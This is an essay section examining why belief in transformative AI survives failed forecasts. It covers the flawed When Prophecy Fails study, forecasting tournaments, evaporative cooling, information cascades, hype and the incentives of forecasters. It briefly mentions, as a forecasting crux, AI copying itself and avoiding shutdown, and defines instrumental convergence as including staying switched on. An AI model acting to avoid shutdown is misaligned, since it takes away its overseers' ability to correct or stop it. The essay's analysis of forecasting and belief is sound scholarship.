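*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines of the time. The group had been looking for converts long before December. Laughead's letters about the flood appeared in a magazine in September and October, the group was planning a book, and Martin believed extraterrestrials had ordered her to spread the news. Two days before the flood was due, the psychologists noted that recruiting was becoming organised.

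The group also broke up soon afterwards. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She then taught new followers for decades, and they compiled 24 volumes of her teachings. The volumes contain no defense of the prophecy or of the message that explained its failure.

The psychologists had interfered in the events they described. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When no saucer came, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked Laughead for help, and Laughead answered with his speech about not being able to afford doubt. Riecken then went back inside and declared his doubts were gone, and Martin, visibly cheered, wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer faked messages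 from extraterrestrials for a member of the group.

So a researcher helped produce both the most quoted statement of faith and the reinterpretation that the book treated as the believers' own reaction. Kelly goes further and concludes that the psychologists knowingly misled their readers. The notes show that the psychologists knew about the early recruiting and their own interference, and left much of this out of the book. The notes are weaker evidence about whether the three psychologists still believed their theory.

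In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas agrees that the study had ethical problems but finds Kelly's focus on recruiting narrow. Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed, and Gulyas doubts that a flawed study undermines the idea of cognitive dissonance. Kelly answers that Festinger and his colleagues were writing about the particular prophecy. They also cited the Millerites, who expected Christ to return in 1844, and did not think the Millerites should have given up Christianity when he didn't come.

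### Do failed prophecies usually end a group?

Many scholars of religion came to believe that groups normally survive failed prophecies. Dawson (1999) reviewed the published cases and concluded that many do. Kelly's companion review, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), argues that such failures often destroy the group. Kelly found that an influential earlier review had given five examples of survival, but two of the groups had disintegrated immediately, one had lost many members, and one case could not be verified. Dawson had counted a Canadian group as a survivor although, according to his own source, it was already defunct. The evidence is also skewed toward survivors, because scholars can visit a group that still exists much more easily than one that broke up in a few weeks.

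Some groups do survive failed predictions, though. Balch studied a Baha'i sect whose leader set twenty dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters between 1980 and 1995, so some people must still have been listening after the nineteenth. Even so, earlier research on that sect found that a failed date left it smaller and less enthusiastic. Studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who have survived several failed dates, found that the failures hurt recruitment. These findings don't match the surge of conviction described in Festinger's book.

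Laboratory evidence for cognitive dissonance has weakened too. In a standard experiment, people write an essay arguing against their own opinion. Some are told they can choose whether to write it, while others are given little choice. The theory predicts that those who chose freely will shift further towards the essay's position, because they can't tell themselves they had to write it. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024) repeated this with nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories and found no significant difference between the two groups.

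Both groups shifted compared with people who wrote a neutral essay. Arguing for a position therefore seems to change people's minds, but perhaps because they persuade themselves with their own arguments, which would not require any discomfort. The result casts doubt on one popular way of demonstrating dissonance but doesn't rule out the theory. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the failed replication, discusses evidence from outside the laboratory, including military conscription and fraternity hazing.

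### What is left of the comparison with AI

The failed prophecy in *When Prophecy Fails* probably didn't strengthen the group's belief, so the book is poor evidence that failed forecasts strengthen belief in AI. Kelly's account fits the history of AI better. Martin soon dropped the dated prophecy, but she and the Laugheads kept their broader belief in extraterrestrials. Similarly, by the mid-1970s few AI researchers still defended the early deadlines, though many still expected machine intelligence eventually.

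That resemblance doesn't show that the broader belief was irrational in both cases. Martin's only evidence for extraterrestrials was the messages she believed she was receiving, while AI researchers had working programs whose improvement anyone could check. Laughead felt unable to doubt because he had given up so much, and the comparison is most useful as a warning that a researcher or investor who has staked a career or a fortune on AI could feel the same. But that is a guess about people's feelings, and the evidence that such feelings sustain beliefs after a failed prediction is now much weaker than it seemed for sixty years.

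### Doubters and the AI effect

Doubters have their own excuse, known in the field as the AI effect. Once a machine can do a task, people stop thinking that the task requires intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed this up by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. If doubters use the word that way, nothing a machine achieves can count against them.

Chess is the classic case. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also have general intelligence. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

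Hofstadter's new opinion was correct in the relevant sense, even though it looks like moving the goalposts. Deep Blue won the match the following year and could do nothing except play chess. His prediction about how chess and general intelligence were connected had failed, and he said openly that he had changed his mind.

Hubert Dreyfus was less open about it. After he lost to Richard Greenblatt's chess program, he defended the wording of his earlier remark. He should also have admitted that his evidence for a nearby limit had weakened.

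The mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 are a harder test for doubters. AI has reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A doubter can say that mathematics suits machines because a computer can check every step. This is a good explanation, and it fits AI's slower progress at writing and planning. But it was just as available in 2022, when most informed people thought an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 was very unlikely. An explanation is less convincing if nobody used it to predict the success beforehand. It would become more convincing if doubters used it to predict correctly what comes next, for example that AI will keep struggling to organise a wedding while it proves more theorems.

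The best defence of doubters is that a machine can pass a test without having the ability the test was designed to measure. A person who does well in a law exam can usually also advise a client, because the same years of study produce both skills. A machine may have learned in a completely different way, so its exam score may be a poor guide to how well it would advise a client. Reading-comprehension benchmarks and automatic tests of code have both misled people in this way.

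This defence is convincing when the doubter can identify the shortcut and test for it. Bryan Caplan suspected that GPT-4 had memorised the answers, so he tried it on an exam for a new course, and he dropped the suspicion when it came top. A doubter who only says that the machine "doesn't really understand" should describe a further task it would fail. Otherwise the doubter may be right, but has made no prediction about what AI will do.

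### Debates that moved almost nobody

In principle, the views of people who share their evidence and trust one another's honesty should move closer together. The XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, encouraged this by paying participants for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. The largest disagreement was about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion.

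They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. This fits Kunda's finding that people take more care when they expect to answer for their judgements. The same pattern would appear if the worried participants believed that AI would become dangerous only later.

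The format may also be to blame. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* recalled hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. One suspected that dividing people into teams had made them stubborn. Many dropped out, and a commenter put the rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

The institute then ran a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued online and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's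 arguments well, but they still disagreed enormously.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
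| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the worried group's drop from 25% to 20% had little to do with the debate. Of the six who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after GPT-4.

The sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive as confidently as the worried group did, but they thought that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be very hard. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for less intelligent ones. They also put more trust in arguments with many theoretical steps. People can hold such different starting assumptions without any wish to deceive themselves, so the failure to agree is only weak evidence of motivated reasoning on either side.

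The researchers also asked participants to find "cruxes", events by 2030 that would most change their minds. One of the best was METR or a similar group finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people they trust would probably change their minds in response to important new evidence, but it could also mean that people follow their friends.

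Researchers in other fields are also slow to change sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Stubbornness about AI may therefore be fairly ordinary.

### Who has admitted being wrong?

Forecasts about AI have changed more in response to events than to debate, and some people on both sides have publicly admitted misjudging AI progress. Rob Wiblin and Andrej Karpathy had expected too little and took back their pessimism, though Karpathy was judging better tools by then. Others had expected too much. Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly about radiologists, and Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo published a grade showing that events in 2025 had progressed more slowly than in their scenario.

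An admission of error is more convincing if the person's next forecast changes too. Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI later when progress in 2025 was slower than he had expected, and earlier again when it sped up in 2026. Musk also admits he is too optimistic, but he kept announcing equally ambitious deadlines.

These examples can't show whether optimists or sceptics are more honest, because people who never admit a mistake don't appear among them. To compare the two groups fairly, a researcher could start with a list of failed forecasts, such as the nine Jessica Taylor found for 2025, add a similar list of failed sceptical forecasts, and check what each forecaster said afterwards.

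### How to tell motive from reason

Whether it is rational to keep a belief after a failed forecast depends on what the believer thought beforehand. Tetlock's method can test whether people revise their beliefs as much as those earlier views require. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 60% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2040. She agrees in advance that a good year for AI research is twice as likely if transformative AI will arrive by 2040 as if it won't, and that a bad year is half as likely. By Bayes' rule, a good year should raise her estimate to 75%, and a bad year should lower it to 43%.

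If the year is bad and she lowers her estimate only to 57%, she has moved 3 of the 17 points she agreed to, which could still be caution. But if she moves all the way to 75% after a good year and barely moves after a bad one, and does this repeatedly, motivated reasoning becomes a much better explanation. The same test works for a doubter who starts at 10%, accepts every disappointing result at once and finds a flaw in every impressive one.

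Researchers could strengthen the test by comparing people who have a career or money at stake with equally knowledgeable people who don't. They could also show both groups the same study with its conclusion reversed, to see whether people criticise its methods only when they dislike the result.

Very little of this evidence exists for AI. Surveys record what people expect, and repeated surveys such as LEAP show how those expectations change, but they generally don't show how much respondents had said beforehand they would change their minds. The closest to a proper test is the institute's 2023 study, because its 22 participants estimated how much particular events would change their forecasts. Most of those events will have either happened or not by 2030, and the researchers could then ask the participants for new forecasts and compare the actual changes with the ones they predicted.

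## How do communities, careers and investment sustain belief in transformative AI?

Belief in transformative AI can outlast a failed forecast even when the forecaster abandons that belief, because other people may adopt it later. Something like this happened between the 1970s and the 2010s.

According to Hans Moravec, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was saying it would take between five and 500 years. Muehlhauser quotes both statements, as well as the early researcher Nils Nilsson, who recalled that the field turned from general problem solvers to expert programs during the 1970s. The few people who still published dates for human-level AI, such as Moravec, based them on the growth of computing power rather than on the expert systems that excited investors.

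A small group of futurists took up the idea in the 1990s. On mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, they discussed transhumanism (using technology to escape ageing and other human limits) and the singularity (a point at which self-improving machines would change the world beyond recognition). One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI and later started LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. According to a history of these movements by Globaia, many LessWrong members concluded that working on AI was the best use of a well-trained mind. Ben Goertzel, another transhumanist, co-edited a 2007 book that helped spread the term "artificial general intelligence". Most AI researchers kept their distance, and HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) reports that AGI was considered "crackpot stuff" in the early 2000s.

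The idea then reached people who could raise money. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, gave even odds that AGI would arrive by 2028. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) says AGI became mainstream in 2018, when OpenAI declared that its mission was to make AGI benefit everyone. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

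Belief in transformative AI has lasted partly because new believers replaced those who gave up. If 90 of 100 believers give up after a failed forecast and 200 newcomers adopt the belief thirty years later, a historian who counts believers will see the belief grow, even though most of the original group changed their minds. Most people who expect transformative AI today were not forecasting it in the 1960s, so they have no failed forecasts of their own from that time to explain.

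The newcomers inherited I. J. Good's idea that machines would design better machines, and added an argument from computing power that the first generation had hardly used. Some older researchers remembered their own failed forecasts, and so warned younger colleagues against overclaiming during the boom of the early 1980s. But people who join the field decades later know those failures only as history.

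### Who enters, who stays, who answers and who gets quoted

A group can look much more confident than the population it came from even if nobody has changed their mind. In this invented example, 10,000 students consider a career in AI, and a tenth of them expect transformative AI soon. At every career stage, the believers are more likely than the doubters to continue to the next.

| Stage | Believers | Doubters | Believers' share |
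|---|---|---|---|
| Consider a career in AI | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Enter the field | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| Are still there after ten years | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Answer a survey about AI's future | 40 | 27 | 60% |
| Appear in the press | 10 | 3 | 77% |

The strongest evidence is for selection in who enters the field, since AGI researchers predict earlier dates for advanced AI than other AI researchers do. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the notes for part of a 2014 online course on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, concludes from such gaps that selection probably moves the median date by no more than a few decades. That is still a large effect when people disagree over whether the date is 2030 or 2050.

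The same notes compare surveys with public statements by similar people, and find that the dates in surveys are 0 to 23 years later than those in the statements. This fits the idea that people with exciting forecasts are more likely to publish them, though the notes call the comparison cursory. There is less evidence about who keeps working on AGI, because researchers who decide it is hopeless can move to another topic without saying why, and few surveys follow people who leave.

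Career concerns can also lead researchers to understate their forecasts. Nilsson observed that AI researchers remembered the field's embarrassments and tried to stay respectable, for instance by describing their work as building modest tools. A scientist who privately expected human-level machines by 2030 might have said nothing in 2005, when raising the subject could damage a reputation. Some of the later rise in stated confidence may have come from people admitting beliefs they already held.

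Selection can also happen during a single argument. Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a five-step case for transformative AI, and at each step 40% of those still listening reject the step and stop. About 78 people accept all five steps. They can truthfully say that most people who know the whole argument agree with it, and that every objection failed to convince most of those who considered it, even though 92% of the original audience rejected one of the steps.

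A survey of AI experts found a similar pattern in beliefs about risk, with the least worried respondents also the least familiar with the ideas behind the worry. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Learning the argument may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn it. But 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the concern has spread far beyond those who studied the whole case. The same filtering happens in sound subjects, since people who reject the basics of quantum mechanics seldom study it further.

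### Evaporative cooling

Yudkowsky's *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) argues that after a failed prophecy or a scandal, a group's least committed members leave first, so those who remain are more committed on average. With fewer doubters to answer them, they may then talk one another into stronger views. The name comes from a method physicists use to cool a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. A commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example* notes that the political theorist Russell Hardin had proposed the mechanism earlier under another name.

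A group can become more confident in transformative AI after a disappointing year, even if every member rightly becomes less confident, because the doubters may leave. For example, ten people might give transformative AI by 2040 chances of 90, 90, 80, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30 and 10%, an average of 60%. If everyone lowers their estimate by five percentage points and the three most doubtful members leave, the average of the remaining seven is 69%.

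Yudkowsky's examples are mostly recollections. In one, a few members of a transhumanist mailing list insulted the libertarians until most of them quit, and the discussion shifted politically leftward. He also starts from the premise that groups often come back stronger after a failed prophecy, but the most famous evidence for that, *When Prophecy Fails*, has turned out to be unreliable.

AI researchers in the 1970s who lost faith in forecasts of human-level machines seem to have stayed in the field, which softened its average belief. Their jobs did not depend on the forecasts, so they could build something narrower. Evaporative cooling, in which doubters leave and the average belief of those who remain grows stronger, is more plausible in groups that exist because of the belief. Someone at a charity devoted to the dangers of advanced AI who stops expecting advanced AI has little reason to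 stay. Testing whether this has happened would require knowing what the people who left believed, and good records of that are hard to find.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the same LEAP panellists twice, so departing doubters can't explain the rise it found in their expectations of AI's impact. Most of these panellists changed little, but 15% raised their forecast by more than one level on the scale and 11% lowered it by more than one. The panel is not a community of believers, though, so it can't show whether such communities have lost enthusiasm.

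### Information cascades and borrowed opinions

In an information cascade, people sensibly copy those who spoke before them, so their own evidence stops affecting what the group believes. Suppose people announce in turn whether AGI will arrive by 2040. They start with even odds, and each has private evidence that points the right way two times out of three. The first two say yes. The third person's evidence points to no, but the two earlier answers outweigh it. The odds are now 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1 in favour, so she says yes too. She would have said yes whatever her evidence, so the fourth person learns nothing from her answer and faces the same choice, as does everyone after him.

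A hundred people may then agree because of just two hints. If people follow their own hint when the evidence is evenly balanced, one in five cascades settles on the wrong answer. If 101 people instead voted using only their own hints, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

Friends can make a similar mistake without speaking in turn. *A potential problem with group epistemics* describes people who treat one another's beliefs as evidence and forget that those beliefs rest on some of the same facts. For example, two friends each think there is a 50% chance that AGI is near. They read the same report, which is three times as likely to appear if AGI is near than if it isn't, so each should move to 75%. If each then counts the other's 75% as new evidence, both will move to 90%, although neither has learned anything more about AI.

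There is some direct evidence that people in AI safety circles borrow opinions. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* argues that most people have no time to form their own view and should say whose view they are repeating. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and a forum for effective altruists (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good) answered a survey on the subject that it had invited readers to take. The most common answers were themselves and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any of the rest. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Holden Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The organisers thought that Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano relied on similar assumptions, so consulting all three would have been closer to hearing one opinion than three.

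One reader later suspected that they had claimed an independent view when they had absorbed the beliefs of the people around them. If others did the same, the survey understates how much people borrow their views from others. It also relied on volunteers, who may not be typical of either forum.

If everyone were copying earlier forecasts, there would be much more agreement than anyone has found. At the time of the survey, Kokotajlo expected AGI much sooner than Cotra did, so people who deferred to one disagreed with people who deferred to the other. AI researchers' forecasts are even more scattered, and the forecasts of participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament barely converged in four months. Copying explains why dates cluster within a circle of friends better than it explains why so many unconnected people now expect transformative AI.

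### Promises that create obligations

Sociologists of expectations study what promises cause people to do. Harro van Lente worked out much of the theory in the 1990s, and he, Mads Borup, Nik Brown and Kornelia Konrad drew the research together in 2006. In the typical sequence, a scientist promises a useful technology and a funder pays for it. The scientist is then obliged to deliver, with milestones to meet and staff to employ. Rivals notice the money and start their own projects to avoid falling behind. Eventually many people would lose something if the promise were abandoned, and their combined work makes it more likely to come true.

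Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Chipmakers came to treat the trend as a timetable, and their trade association planned research and investment around it. Sarma and colleagues recount that Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it did not keep pace.

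AI companies have had a similar timetable since 2020, when researchers at OpenAI published "scaling laws" showing that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computing power. A company could then estimate what a larger model would achieve before paying for it. The expectation of progress helped attract the investment that paid for larger models.

Promises about AI can also commit the people who make them to further exaggeration. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said in the early 1980s that when funding was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) describes a modern "novelty trap", in which investors want quick results, so researchers exaggerate the speed and originality of their work and say less about whether it is safe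 and reliable. The paper cites the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on an image-recognition benchmark and used the results in its marketing.

Expectations can speed up a technology's development only if the technology is feasible. Japan's Fifth Generation project had a bold promise, government money and anxious foreign rivals, but it still failed. Chipmakers could keep to Moore's timetable only because smaller components were physically possible.

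Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks could not do certain things. Funding for neural networks then shrank to almost nothing, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes. Today's AI grew out of neural networks, but for years anyone could cite their lack of results as a sign that the method was poor, even though part of the reason was that few people had money to work on it.

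Forecasts attract money, so a forecaster shouldn't treat investment as independent confirmation. If investors spend billions because they have read that AGI is close, their spending adds no evidence beyond what they read. It may still be a reason to expect AGI sooner, since the money pays for research.

### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves thinks belief in AGI lasts because nobody can test it. He introduces the term "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilisation that are so vague and distant that people can hardly check them now. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints its buyers, but these promises keep attracting money and attention because their fulfilment is always in the future. He says this is also true of nuclear fusion.

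He finds nine kinds of uncertainty that protect the promise of AGI. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. A company that promises AGI can change the definition, the product and the date, whereas one that promises a better insulin must eventually show that it works in patients. The same promise of AGI can also appeal to investors who want different things from it.

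Some of his examples are convincing. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If "a few" can mean two to five, the phrase covers early 2030 to mid-2038. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI as a system that earned at least $100 billion in profit, which is easy to measure but is weak evidence of intelligence.

The theory works less well for forecasts that people can check. Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028, a date that will soon arrive, and some of the same industry's claims about code, benchmarks and revenue have already come true or failed. Deep hype better describes the promises that AGI will end scarcity or let humanity colonise the galaxy.

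Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes part of what he needs to show. He calls AGI a fiction because it is not technically feasible, though he acknowledges elsewhere that researchers disagree about its feasibility. He counts both hopeful and frightening statements, and both near and distant dates, as signs of the same hype, so it is hard to think of anything an AI company could say that would count against his theory. He criticizes the companies' claims for the same fault. He could make his theory testable by predicting, for example, that companies with vague definitions of AGI will raise more money than equally capable companies with exact ones.

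### Who gains from which forecast?

The heads of AI companies expect much faster progress and larger effects from AI than most experts do. In January 2025 Altman said AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. That August, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it might take five to ten years. The median expert on the LEAP panel expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued.

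Company leaders gain from optimism because it helps them raise money and recruit staff. But they also see unreleased models before anyone else. People who doubt that AGI is possible seldom found companies to build it, so the leaders would be unusually optimistic even if they were all honest.

LEAP partly tests how much incentives matter. If a stake in AI made people optimistic, LEAP's industry experts should expect faster progress than its economists, computer scientists and policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between these groups and found statistically significant differences in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. However, only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at the leading AI companies, so the test is weak evidence about the people with the most at stake.

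The superforecasters generally have no career in AI to protect, yet they expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do. They are also more likely to expect AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive (70%, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public). Careers in AI therefore cannot be the main reason informed people take AGI seriously, though they may help explain the gap between the company leaders and everyone else.

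Investors can sustain belief in transformative AI without sharing it. Suppose a venture capitalist puts $10 million into each of ten companies, and each has a 10% chance of returning thirty times the money. She expects most of them to fail, but on average she will turn $100 million into $300 million. She can therefore sensibly fund a founder who is 90% sure of building AGI even if she thinks the chance is 10%. Newspapers may then report her investment as a sign of confidence. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that investors also encourage founders to overpromise, because a bold story helps to attract the next investor.

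The press also gains from bold stories, hopeful or frightening, and researchers supply some of their language. Thais points out that DeepMind, in its paper on the game-playing program AlphaZero, described it as "superhuman" and as learning "without human knowledge", although people had designed it and given it the rules. Journalists who repeat such phrases affect what the public and funders expect, and researchers then hear those expectations from them.

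Charities concerned with the risks of AI also have an interest in this belief, since donors give more when the danger seems large and near. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of AI Impacts, which runs the large surveys of AI researchers and has received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Tim van Erven, one of the critics, thinks that vague questions about catastrophe distract people from more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that it is worth having at least one survey that asks whether AI researchers are worried about human extinction. The funding is a reason to examine the questions closely, because wording does change the answers, but it doesn't show that thousands of researchers answered insincerely.

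The AI Now Institute goes further and claims that the people who warn most loudly about extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky supports this, because Yudkowsky had spent years warning about the technology he helped get funded. Saying that a machine could end the world also implies that it would be extremely powerful.

Sceptics have interests too. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it would lose business if AI forecast as well as they do. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the company objects to excited reports that AI is catching up and argues that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters and AI together. It may be right, but both claims also favour its own product.

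Academic critics can build a reputation by exposing exaggeration, but they sometimes exaggerate themselves. In a 2024 paper, Thais defines hype as any claim about AI without proper evidence, yet she also writes that companies had tested only a handful of prototype self-driving cars on public roads. Waymo had opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix more than three years earlier.

### Is it like a religion or a conspiracy theory?

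Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison with religion in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He found that writers such as Moravec and Ray Kurzweil repeated the pattern of Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, in which the present world is unsatisfactory, a great change is coming soon, and afterwards people will live in perfected bodies in a new world. In the AI version, people copy their minds into machines and God has no part. Goertzel's 2010 *Cosmist Manifesto* fits the pattern well, since it promises an unlimited lifespan to anyone who chooses to leave biology behind.

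In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) calls the all-capable machine a dream "unmoored from reality". He says that once people see this, other parallels with conspiracy thinking become obvious. Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion he interviewed, sees magical thinking in the popular idea of AGI. The philosopher Shannon Vallor told him that people have heard of a computer age and an internet age, but that AGI, unlike computers and the internet, does not exist.

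Vallor's point was equally true of computers in 1930, so it doesn't help distinguish a fantasy from an unfinished invention. The word "conspiracy" also fits poorly, because conspiracy theorists claim to have discovered a secret plot, and AI companies announce their goal on their websites.

More generally, the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the basic mathematics of space rockets around 1900, drew inspiration from Russian cosmism, a partly religious movement that hoped to raise the dead and settle them on other planets. Goertzel's manifesto takes its name from the same movement. Tsiolkovsky's equations were right and rockets reached space, although the hope of raising the dead has not been fulfilled. Anyone who had rejected all of these ideas because of their origin would have been wrong about rockets.

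People outside the community that believes in AGI can also examine most of the evidence about AI's abilities. In 2025 and 2026, mathematicians could check AI's proofs by computer, critics could test the models on tasks they chose themselves, and freelancers could compare the models' work with their own. METR's estimate for Anthropic is an exception, because outsiders have to take it partly on trust.

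The comparison with religion is most useful for claims that nobody can check yet. No test result bears on whether machines will let people live for ever or fill the galaxy with happy minds, so hope, fear and social ties have the most influence over those beliefs. They have less influence over whether people think AI can write software, because anyone who doubts it can ask for a program and run it.
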